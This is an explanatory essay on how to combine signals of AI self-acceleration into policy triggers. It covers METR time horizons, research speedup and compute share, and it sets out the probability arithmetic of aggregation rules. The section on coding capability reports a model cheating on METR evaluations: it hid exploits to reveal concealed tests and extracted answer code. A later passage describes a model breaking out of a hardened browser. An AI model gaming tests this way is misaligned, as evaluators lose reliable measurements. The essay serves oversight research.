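# Rules for combining several signals into a trigger for AI self-acceleration

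## What the trigger must detect and which signals are available

A trigger for AI self-acceleration is an advance commitment by a government or an AI company to respond in a stated way once certain measurements reach certain levels. The response might be an outside audit, tighter security or a pause in training. AI companies already use their own systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and that work goes into the next, more capable systems. If this help grows large enough, AI progress speeds up. Nobody can measure this speed directly, so the designer of a trigger has to decide how to combine several imperfect measurements into one decision.

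### The target condition

The trigger must detect a target condition, which is AI substantially speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides that development roughly into engineers' tasks (coding, monitoring experiments, fixing bugs) and scientists' tasks (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, deciding which ideas deserve computing power). The report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. At that time, AI helped mostly with the engineers' tasks.

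The target condition concerns the speed of research, which can differ from how much of it is automated. If coding takes 60% of a research project's time and AI makes coding ten times faster, the project takes 40 + 6 = 46% of its former time, a speedup of about 2.2. Even instantaneous coding would give a speedup of only 2.5, because the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit the speedup of the whole (Amdahl's law). If AI later makes the remaining 40% ten times faster as well, the total speedup jumps to 10. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) therefore note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that measures of automation could be high without any acceleration, and that automating one last bottleneck could accelerate progress dramatically while those measures barely change.

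"Substantially" needs to be defined by a number or at least a test. Chan and colleagues cite two definitions that companies have adopted. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, made in one year. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement requires a model to help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. A model could pass OpenAI's test well before the pace of progress doubled, so a trigger built for one definition will seem early or late by the other.

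Toner and colleagues give two reasons not to wait until the acceleration is obvious. People would understand and control less of the research as AI did more of it, and they would have less time to respond to each new capability. Companies also use new models internally before release, so a large acceleration could continue for some time with few visible effects outside. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this lack of visibility in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that most of the research happens inside the companies and that policy makers cannot easily tell how fast it is going.

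Even with better measurements, people could still disagree about what the signals mean. Participants at the CSET workshop disagreed about whether automation would compound or stall, and each camp could explain away evidence for the other. People who expect a plateau can say that AI has automated only the tasks that are easy to specify, and people who expect an explosion can call every remaining bottleneck temporary. Setting the rule before the data come in at least stops people from choosing their interpretation afterwards.

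### Coding capability

Among the signals, coding capability has the longest public record. Its usual measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, produces the figures. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then fit a logistic curve for each AI agent, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the horizon at a success rate *p* as

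$$\text{horizon}(p) = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* expresses how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success the formula becomes *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

The measured time horizon depends heavily on the choice of *p*. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 put the time horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success, with an interval from 5 to 61 hours, and at about 1.5 hours for 80%. That eightfold gap implies a *β* of two-thirds, and on the same curve the horizon at 90% success is about 27 minutes (author's arithmetic). A trigger set at "a time horizon of eight hours" is therefore incomplete without a success rate, because by these estimates the same models exceed eight hours at 50% success and fall far short of it at 80%.

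Capability tends to rise before delegation, because a model must be able to do the work before a company can hand it over. Published capability figures give less advance warning, because METR measures public models, skips some for lack of capacity, and depends on companies for early access. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days and used five tasks to assess the model's effect on AI research. Metavert notes that METR judged that the companies' internal models in early 2026 likely had time horizons of 16 hours or more, when the public frontier was 12 hours.

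METR has few long tasks with which to measure time horizons. When it enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more, and it had timed humans on only five of those (METR, 2026). Even with the larger suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR's February progress report (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and METR treats measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable in its tracker. Published measurements can also be revised. METR found a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, and its data file lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12.0 hours, while the first published figure was about 14.5, as Metavert records. If a trigger's threshold had been between those figures, the model would have exceeded it at first and fallen below it after the revision, even though the model itself had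 not changed.

Cheating distorts the measurement more than any of these problems. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a concealed set of tests in one case, and extracted source code containing the expected answer in another. In its June evaluation of that model, METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same basic agent setup. The model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. Any threshold between 12 and 70 hours would have fired under the two higher estimates but not the lowest. A trigger based on the time horizon therefore needs a stated rule for scoring cheating as well as a threshold.

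Even a clean measurement covers only tasks that suit a test. Toner and colleagues describe much useful work as "messy", meaning that its instructions are vague, it depends on context and it is hard to grade. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from usage data at OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI completes in real research there are far shorter than METR's benchmark suggests. If he is right, a trigger based on a time-horizon threshold will tend to fire too early. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), goes some way towards meeting his complaint. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none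 that METR's staff considered useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. The exponential trend still continued on some capabilities.

### Research speedup

Research speedup is how many times faster AI research or capability progress runs because of AI. It is the signal closest to the condition the trigger must detect, but a speedup figure means little without the measure it is based on.

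Staff surveys are the cheapest signal to collect. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers, for each kind of task, what percentage speedup they experience and how many hours a week AI saves them. The company holds the answers. A survey can register a change within weeks, well before new models reflect it, but people judge their own productivity badly. They overestimate the speedup when the tools are new, then lower their estimates as they get used to the tools and expect more. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, the granularity and framing of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Individual speedup can also differ from the speedup of the whole organisation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own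 development?* reports that in METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, staff put their own productivity at about 12 times the unassisted level, while the company's capability index was growing 1.9 times as fast as before. Both figures can be accurate, but a trigger with a speedup threshold of 3 would fire on the staff estimate and not on the capability index.

A controlled trial can measure AI's effect on developers' speed by allowing AI on some tasks, forbidding it on others, and comparing the times. METR's early-2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. In a later round, some developers avoided working without AI, a problem that gets worse as the tools improve. METR (2026), explaining a change of design in February, quotes a developer who withheld tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned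 to the condition without AI. Developers running agents also found it hard to report their time, since they worked on something else while they waited. METR considered its central estimate "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect. Withholding the tasks where AI helps most lowers the estimate, so this kind of trial is biased towards missing an acceleration.

Counting output avoids relying on self-report but requires strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to this figure. He argues that if each line has the same quality and wordiness as before, every model implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him, and the result depends mostly on the assumption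 about quality.

The remaining measure is the growth rate of a capability index, which condenses many benchmark scores into one number for each model. Analysts fit one line through the models of an earlier period and another through recent models, then take the ratio of the slopes. If the index used to rise 14 points a year and now rises 21, progress is 1.5 times as fast as before (illustrative numbers). This measure comes closest to matching a pace-based definition, but it lags because the slope can only change after several new models exist. The company also holds the scores of models it has not released.

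The ratio alone also doesn't identify the cause. More training compute or better data can steepen the line without any contribution from AI researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reservations METR attached to its own calculation. An index made of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement, and unusually slow growth in the earlier period would make the recent rate look better than it is. On the other hand, automating more research tasks could accelerate progress beyond what the ratio shows.

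### Agent compute share

Agent compute share is the fraction of a developer's computing power spent on running AI agents that do its research and engineering. It is relevant because a company that hands research over to agents needs computing power to run them. Chan and colleagues propose a broader version, the distribution of compute across training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models and service to customers. A shift towards internal use suggests more automation, particularly if internal use grows faster than customer use, since business growth alone would raise both.

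Companies already track their computing power closely for planning and cost control, so Chan and colleagues rate the measure moderately to highly feasible. The main work is deciding how to classify each use, such as whether an agent that debugs a training run counts as research or overhead, and two companies may decide differently. Chan and colleagues rate the information as highly sensitive because it reveals resources and productivity to competitors, and they recommend reporting it confidentially to governments. Outsiders can estimate compute use from spending, but not in the detail this signal requires. METR did see agent spending over time at Anthropic, according to the list of evidence quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but the list gives no figure.

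This signal probably moves after capability and before index growth, because a company first needs agents worth running, then runs them at scale, and only later trains models that incorporate their results. The signal can be too low or too high. More efficient agents do the same research with less compute, which lowers the share even if automation is constant or rising. The share rises when customer demand falls, which is unrelated to research, and when agents use compute on work nobody uses.

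A cruder relative is the capital share of research spending:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

Chan and colleagues rate the capital share of AI R&D spending as highly feasible to measure, because ordinary accounts contain all the data needed. But one huge training run or a rise in chip prices raises this share just as automation would, so they suggest reading it together with the distribution of compute, which separates spending on running models from spending on training them.

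### Why one signal is not enough

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, which they describe as "most useful in combination". No metric correlates perfectly with automation or its effects, and one can make up for the weakness of another. For example, they consider greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions and more defects in AI-generated work far more worrying together than either would be alone. Among the signals here, a long time horizon with a flat agent compute share suggests that the AI has abilities the company is not using. A rising compute share with flat index growth suggests heavy use that has not yet sped up progress.

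Signals compensate for one another only where their errors differ. The time horizon and the capability index both rest on benchmarks, so unrealistically clean tasks can inflate both. Staff surveys and compute records both come from the company, which Chan and colleagues think might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They recommend that independent third parties corroborate such figures.

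Toner and colleagues sort their indicators by much the same trade-off. Broad capability measures and benchmarks specific to AI research may be leading indicators, but they reflect real use poorly. Signs from inside companies, such as hiring patterns, the size of the tasks that staff delegate to AI, and the gap between internal and released models, reflect real use but may be lagging indicators. The workshop marked three indicators as both especially valuable and easy to collect: performance on long tasks, measurements of research progress, and researchers' impressions. It gave the distribution of research spending neither mark. This is a less favorable view than that of Chan and colleagues, and one reason for caution about agent compute share.

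The CSET report arranges benchmarks in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. The report identified no benchmarks for the top two levels. Full automation requires both, and data on them may arrive only shortly before it happens. The report suggests tracking how quickly AI moves from one level to the next, which a designer could add as a fourth signal.

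### From readings to a decision

A signal threshold is the level at which a single signal counts as fired. For example, a designer might choose a time horizon of 8 hours at 80% success, a research speedup of 2 measured by index growth, and an agent compute share of 25%. The trigger is the combined decision that sets off the stated response, and the aggregation rule turns the signal readings into that decision. Each occasion has four possible outcomes.

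| | Trigger fires | Trigger stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Target condition holds** | Correct warning | Missed warning |
| **Target condition does not hold** | False alarm | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the probability that a signal, or the whole trigger, fires when the target condition holds (the top row). The false-alarm rate is the probability that it fires when the condition does not hold (the bottom row). A hypothetical signal that fires in 8 of 10 periods of real acceleration and in 1 of 10 ordinary periods has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Lowering a threshold usually raises both rates. Nobody can yet measure these rates for the signals described here, because there is no long record of accelerations that later proved real or false. Any hit rate assigned to them is a judgement, and a designer should vary it to see whether the choice of rule changes.

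Four aggregation rules cover most designs. An any-of rule fires the trigger when at least one signal has fired, an all-of rule only when every signal has, and a k-of-n rule when at least k of the n signals have, for instance two of three. A weighted index scales and weights the readings into a single score and fires the trigger when that score reaches a threshold. With illustrative readings of 10 hours, a speedup of 1.6 and a compute share of 30%, and the thresholds above, the any-of and two-of-three rules fire the trigger and the all-of rule does not. The index may or may not fire it, depending on how much weight the designer gave to the speedup.

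## Calculating false alarms and missed warnings for each rule

How often a trigger is wrong depends on how often its signals are wrong and on the rule that combines them. Engineers face the same problem when they pool yes-or-no reports from many sensors. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) explains that a central unit combines the reports with an OR, AND or k-out-of-n rule, and that engineers judge each rule by its overall probabilities of detection and false alarm. Doctors who combine diagnostic tests use the same formulas under other names. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the any-of (OR) rule "believe the positive" and the all-of (AND) rule "believe the negative".

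### From single signals to the whole trigger

The calculation is simplest when the signals' errors are independent, meaning that once you know whether the target condition holds, learning that one signal fired gives no clue about the others. The signals can still fire together often, because a real acceleration raises all of them. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) make the same assumption for medical tests in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, but warn that real tests may be correlated and that manufacturers typically don't report by how much. Signals of AI progress share some errors too, so results based on independence are a first approximation.

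Let *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ be the hit rates of three signals. An all-of trigger fires only if every signal does, and the probabilities of independent events multiply:

$$\text{all-of hit rate} = h_1 h_2 h_3$$

An any-of trigger stays silent only if every signal does, so its hit rate is one minus the probability of complete silence:

$$\text{any-of hit rate} = 1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)(1-h_3)$$

For a 2-of-3 trigger, the designer adds up the probabilities of the three possible pairs. Each pair includes the case in which all three signals fire, so the sum counts that case three times and the designer subtracts it twice:

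$$\text{2-of-3 hit rate} = h_1h_2 + h_1h_3 + h_2h_3 - 2h_1h_2h_3$$

Putting the signals' false-alarm rates in place of their hit rates gives the trigger's false-alarm rate.

With more signals these expressions become long, but they collapse into one formula if every signal has the same quality. The number of signals that fire then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The probability that at least *k* of *n* signals fire is

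$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ of } n) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i}\,(1-p)^{n-i}$$

Here *p* is the probability that a single signal fires. It equals the hit rate when the target condition holds and the false-alarm rate when it does not. The number of signals that fire is *i*. The probability that a particular set of *i* signals all fire is *pⁱ*, and the probability that none of the others do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. The binomial coefficient counts the possible sets of *i* signals, which is 3 when *i* = 2 and *n* = 3. The sum runs from *k* to *n* because the trigger also fires when more than *k* signals do. Setting *k* = 1 gives the any-of rule, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting *k* = *n* gives the all-of rule, *pⁿ*.

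*Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) notes that when yes-or-no signals are identical and independent, the number of alarms carries all the relevant information and the optimal rule has the k-of-n form. The best *k* depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed warning.

### Three signals worked in full

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three signals has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. The probability that exactly two signals fire is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384 when the target condition holds and 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027 when it does not. The probabilities for other numbers of signals are calculated the same way (author's arithmetic).

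| Signals that fire | Probability if the target condition holds | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 0.729 |
| Exactly one | 0.096 | 0.243 |
| Exactly two | 0.384 | 0.027 |
| All three | 0.512 | 0.001 |

A rule's hit rate and false-alarm rate are each the sum of the corresponding probabilities in the rows where the rule fires. For the 2-of-3 rule, the hit rate is 0.384 + 0.512 = 0.896 and the false-alarm rate is 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

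**Three-signal table** (illustrative signals with hit rate 0.8 and false-alarm rate 0.1; author's arithmetic)

| Rule | Hit rate | Missed warnings | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Any-of | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.271 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| All-of | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.001 |

The any-of rule almost never misses an acceleration, but it raises a false alarm in more than a quarter of ordinary reviews. The all-of rule almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses nearly half of the accelerations. Only the 2-of-3 rule makes both errors less often than a single signal does.

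The pattern comes from how many signals must be wrong at once. *Average Error Probability in Wireless Sensor Networks with Imperfect Sensing and Communication* (2015) describes the any-of and all-of rules as opposites. Under any-of, one wrong signal is enough for a false alarm, but a warning is missed only if every signal is wrong. Under all-of, the reverse is true. A *k*-of-*n* trigger needs *k* wrong signals for a false alarm and *n* − *k* + 1 for a missed warning. These numbers add up to *n* + 1, so with three signals they total four, and a 2-of-3 trigger needs two wrong signals for either error.

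Real signals will differ in quality, which can reduce the advantage of the 2-of-3 rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, research speedup has 0.8 and 0.1, and agent compute share has 0.6 and 0.1. The 2-of-3 rule then has a hit rate of 0.876 and a false-alarm rate of 0.046 (author's arithmetic). It misses slightly more accelerations than the time horizon alone would, but raises less than a quarter as many false alarms.

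Some limits hold even when the signals' errors are not independent. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* reports that, for two tests, the false-alarm rate under any-of cannot exceed the sum of the single rates, and the hit rate under all-of cannot fall below the sum of the hit rates minus one. By the same reasoning, the three signals above have a false-alarm rate of at most 0.3 under any-of and a hit rate of at least 0.4 under all-of (author's arithmetic).

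### Adding more signals

Adding two more signals of the same quality increases the number of possible rules. The any-of rule's false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, while its hit rate, already close to 1, can improve only slightly.

| Rule with five signals (illustrative; author's arithmetic) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 0.9997 | 0.410 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.993 | 0.081 |
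| 3-of-5 | 0.942 | 0.009 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.737 | 0.0005 |
| All-of | 0.328 | 0.00001 |

The 3-of-5 rule produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed warnings than 2-of-3. A designer who cares most about missed warnings may prefer 2-of-5, which catches as many accelerations as a rule triggered by any one of three signals, with less than a third as many false alarms.

*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) explains that, as the number of signals grows, the share that fire settles near the hit rate of a single signal if the condition holds and near its false-alarm rate if it does not. A large group can therefore reduce both errors only if the required share, *k*/*n*, lies between those two rates, here 0.1 and 0.8. With more than ten signals, the share required by any-of falls below that range, and its false-alarm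 rate approaches 1 as the number grows. All-of always requires a share of 1, so its hit rate approaches zero and is already 0.11 with ten signals (author's arithmetic). This range is a guide only for large groups. With three signals, any-of requires a share of one-third, which is inside the range, but it still raises more false alarms than one signal alone.

Evidence from radiology suggests that adding signals helps only up to a point. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* found that combining more radiologists' judgements both increased true positives and reduced false positives, but the improvement levelled off at around nine readers. A trigger designer will run short of good signals well before nine, and a fourth benchmark built from the same kind of task as the first three adds much less than the table suggests.

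### Repeated reviews

A trigger that looks safe in one review can be unreliable over a year. If its false-alarm rate is *q* per review and the reviews are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *m* reviews is

$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

Over four quarterly reviews with three signals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 0.72 for any-of (1 − 0.729⁴), 0.11 for 2-of-3 and 0.004 for all-of (illustrative; author's arithmetic). A government that adopted the any-of rule would probably respond to a false alarm within the first year.

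The formula can also convert a yearly limit on false alarms into a limit per review. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% per year, the rate per review must be no more than about 1.3%. The 2-of-3 rule exceeds that limit at 2.8%, but the 3-of-5 rule meets it.

Repeating the review also reduces missed warnings, provided the condition persists. An all-of trigger misses 49% of accelerations at the first review but would miss only about 6% at all four reviews. The 6% figure makes the rule look better than it is, because many of the accelerations it eventually catches would have continued for months before the warning.

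Real quarters are not independent, mainly because the same errors recur. METR relies on estimated human times for most of its long tasks, and a bad estimate distorts every later reading that uses it. Staff surveys contain both recurring errors and errors that vary from quarter to quarter. METR found that Anthropic's survey had a small sample and badly framed questions. The sampling error might go in a different direction next quarter, but the questions would bias the answers again.

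Successive reviews also reuse data. According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 system card put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.5 times or more, about six weeks before METR's report. The Haiku 5.5 card then put it at about 1.7 times, and METR at about 1.9. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than the previous one because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The three estimates share most of their data, so they are not three independent confirmations.

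If the first review's errors repeat exactly all year, four reviews amount to one, and any-of has an annual false-alarm chance of 0.27 instead of 0.72. If each review has an even chance of repeating the previous outcome and is otherwise a fresh draw, the annual chance is 0.53 for any-of and 0.07 for 2-of-3 (illustrative; author's arithmetic). Persistent errors produce fewer separate false alarms, but each false alarm lasts longer, and so does each missed warning. When errors repeat exactly, all-of misses 49% of accelerations after four reviews, the same share as after one. A second review helps most when something in the method has changed, such as the survey sample or the organisation running the tests.

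The false-alarm rate can also change over time. Time horizons have been rising for years. If they keep rising while some bottleneck holds research at its old pace, they will eventually cross a fixed threshold. An any-of rule that includes this signal would then raise a false alarm at every review until someone changed the threshold.

### The order of crossing and the cost of delay

The calculation so far has treated each review as a snapshot, but signals cross their thresholds at different times. An any-of rule fires at the first crossing, an all-of rule at the last, and a k-of-n rule at the *k*-th.

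Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon crosses its threshold at month 0, agent compute share at month 5 and growth of the capability index at month 11. How far AI advances while a rule waits for the later signals depends on the rate of progress. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. METR's original series gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. If the doubling time is *d* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

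| Rule | Fires at month | Growth in task length since month 0, doubling every 4 months | Same, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 2-of-3 | 5 | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| All-of | 11 | 6.7× | 3.0× |

If the time horizon was eight hours when the first signal crossed its threshold, the faster trend brings it to about 19 hours when 2-of-3 fires and 54 hours when all-of does (author's arithmetic). A response designed for eight-hour tasks, such as a human checking each finished piece of work, may be useless by then. Naam would call these growth factors too high for real research. He reports that OpenAI's 80% time horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, waiting for more signals does less harm because the time horizon grows less in the meantime.

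A trigger for acceleration has an additional problem, because waiting does more harm the more progress accelerates. Anthropic's capability index is growing 1.9 times as fast as before, so an 11-month delay allows about 21 months of progress at the old rate. The Indian Express quotes METR's 95% interval for that multiple as 1.5 to 2.8, so the delay could allow anywhere from 16.5 to 31 months of progress (author's arithmetic).

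The review schedule adds delay. With reviews every three months, starting at month 0, nobody acts on the month-5 crossing until month 6 or on the month-11 crossing until month 12. If task length doubles every four months, it will have grown eightfold by month 12. METR says a time-horizon evaluation also typically takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can come much later.

Which rule was right depends on when the acceleration began. If it began at month 5, any-of raised false alarms at the reviews in months 0 and 3, although its supporters would call those early warnings. The 2-of-3 rule fired at the first review after the start. All-of missed the acceleration at months 6 and 9 and fired at month 12. A hit rate therefore needs a deadline, because the same trigger can have very different hit rates under "fires within six months of the start" and "fires eventually".

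An all-of rule may never give a warning even if every signal crosses its threshold, because an early signal can drop back before the last one crosses. In a medical example from Böttcher and colleagues, antibodies can take weeks to develop after a coronavirus infection, and by then a PCR test, which looks for the virus itself, may be negative again. An infected patient might never test positive on both at once. Similarly, agent compute share could fall before the capability index starts to rise if agents become more efficient. The rule should therefore state whether a signal still counts after it drops back, and for how long.

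Crossing dates are also much less certain than "month 5" suggests. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, that range covers about 15 months of progress (author's arithmetic), which is longer than the time between the first and last crossings in the example.

This noise affects the rules differently. In an illustrative case, three signals would all cross their thresholds on the same day if measured perfectly, but the measured crossing dates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of four months. The any-of rule fires at the earliest apparent crossing, which is on average 3.4 months too early. All-of fires at the latest, on average 3.4 months too late, while 2-of-3 fires at the middle one and is right on average. With five signals,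 the bias of any-of and all-of grows to 4.7 months (author's arithmetic).

### Setting the thresholds and the rule together

Moving the thresholds can have the same effect as changing the rule, though people who argue about triggers tend to focus on the rule. In the earlier example, with illustrative readings of 10 hours, a speedup of 1.6 and a compute share of 30%, the all-of rule failed to fire only because the speedup was below its threshold of 2. Lowering that threshold to 1.5 would make the rule fire. If the speedup threshold instead stayed at 2 and the other two rose to 12 hours and 35%, even the any-of rule would not fire.

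Raising a threshold can also make any-of fire as late as 2-of-3. If the time horizon doubles every four months, raising its threshold from 8 to 19 hours delays the crossing by five months. In the earlier example, any-of would then fire at month 5, the same month 2-of-3 fired with the original threshold.

To compare the rules fairly, a designer can adjust the thresholds until every rule has the same false-alarm rate. This requires a model of how a signal's hit rate changes with its threshold. Marshall and colleagues use a standard model in which readings follow a bell curve, with a higher mean when the condition holds than when it does not. A stricter threshold reduces both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and the distance between the curves determines how fast each falls. Curves 2.12 standard deviations apart reproduce the signal with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1.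 The table shows results for three such signals, with thresholds chosen to give each rule a false-alarm rate of 0.028 (illustrative; author's arithmetic).

| Rule | Thresholds | Single signal: hit rate, false-alarm rate | Trigger: hit rate | Trigger: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | Strict | 0.41, 0.009 | 0.80 | 0.028 |
| 2-of-3 | Original | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.028 |
| All-of | Loose | 0.95, 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.028 |

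The large differences in the three-signal table have mostly disappeared. The all-of rule, which caught 51% of accelerations with the original thresholds, now catches 85% and does better than any-of. The choice of rule still matters, since 2-of-3 keeps a modest lead under these assumptions, but much of the original difference between the rules came from holding the thresholds fixed.

*Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) describes choosing the best thresholds for both the individual sensors and the final decision as a major difficulty, because the outcome depends on how the sensors' decisions interact. *Distributed Detection Fusion via Monte Carlo Importance Sampling* (2016) describes an earlier algorithm that searches for both sets of thresholds at once. A committee designing an AI trigger has no data for such a search, but it can still recalculate the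 trigger's false alarm and missed warning rates whenever someone proposes a new threshold.

Without that step, the thresholds listed in the annex can undo a compromise on the rule. Suppose the parties agree on a 2-of-3 rule and later adopt the strict thresholds from the table. The trigger then catches only 37% of accelerations, fewer than any one of its signals would catch alone. With the loose thresholds, the same rule and signals catch 99% of accelerations and raise false alarms in 22% of ordinary reviews (illustrative; author's arithmetic).

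## Using any-of and all-of rules

Signals of AI self-acceleration often measure different things, although the calculations so far treated them as repeated measurements of one thing. When they do measure different things, the choice between any-of and all-of depends on how each signal relates to the target condition and how burdensome the response is.

### The case for any-of

An any-of rule works best when the danger can arise in different ways and each signal covers only one of them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI agents might improve AI quickly, both of which it calls speculative. Agents could improve their own algorithms, which would make them better at improving algorithms. Or models could get better at learning, for example by generating training data, training on it and then generating better data.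 A signal based on agents' coding would probably detect the first but could miss the second, which may need little new code.

Suppose 60% of accelerations take the first route and 40% the second. Each route has one signal, which catches 90% of the cases on its own route and none on the other. Across all accelerations, the two signals have hit rates of only 54% and 36%, but an any-of rule catches 90% and an all-of rule catches none. The formulas for independent signals predict 71% and 19% (author's arithmetic), so they understate the advantage of an any-of rule when the routes are separate.

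An any-of rule also works well when the response to a trigger takes little effort. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) begins with a quick check of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through full testing. A model qualifies if either its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) has grown at least fourfold or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. The second condition catches models that improved without a large new training run. The response is further testing, so a false alarm mostly wastes staff time. But Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six after finding that frequent testing was making the tests less thorough.

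OpenAI uses any-of rules to trigger much more drastic responses. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model Astra had reached this level.

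The evidence OpenAI described mostly concerned the first condition. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. If the two conditions had been joined by "and", OpenAI would also have had to show that the model could plan a novel attack. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, then prepared to release the model. One piece of evidence can more easily justify a halt that ends once the safeguards are ready.

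Any single signal can fire an any-of trigger, including the least reliable one. Agent compute share can rise merely because customers left, so a designer should include it only if the response would still be reasonable in that case.

### The case for all-of

An all-of rule makes sense when each signal rules out an innocent explanation for the others. A sceptic can attribute a long time horizon to unused ability, a high agent compute share to useless work, or faster index growth to extra chips. If all three signals have fired, the sceptic needs all three explanations at once.

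The extra certainty of an all-of rule matters most when the response is hard to undo. A company that stops training for a year may lose its best researchers to a rival and never get them back. A government that shuts down a data centre because of a false alarm will probably struggle to win cooperation for its next warning, even if that warning is correct.

An all-of rule adds no missed warnings if every signal is necessary for the target condition and is measured well, because each signal then fires whenever the condition holds, giving it a hit rate of 1. But if one in five accelerations happens without a given signal, no all-of rule that includes that signal can catch more than 80% of accelerations.

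Anthropic's 2025 policy relied on a condition of this kind. It let the company rule out both of its thresholds for AI research if a model could not yet do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that can't do such tasks is unlikely to automate a researcher's job, so the condition seems safe for ruling out automation. It is less safe for ruling out acceleration, because many agents doing one-hour tasks under human direction could still speed up research.

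OpenAI's criteria for which risks to track show how an unnecessary condition can enter an all-of rule. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Measurability matters to a company that has to run tests, but a risk can be severe before anyone knows how to measure it. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a second list, "Research Categories", which includes capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously.

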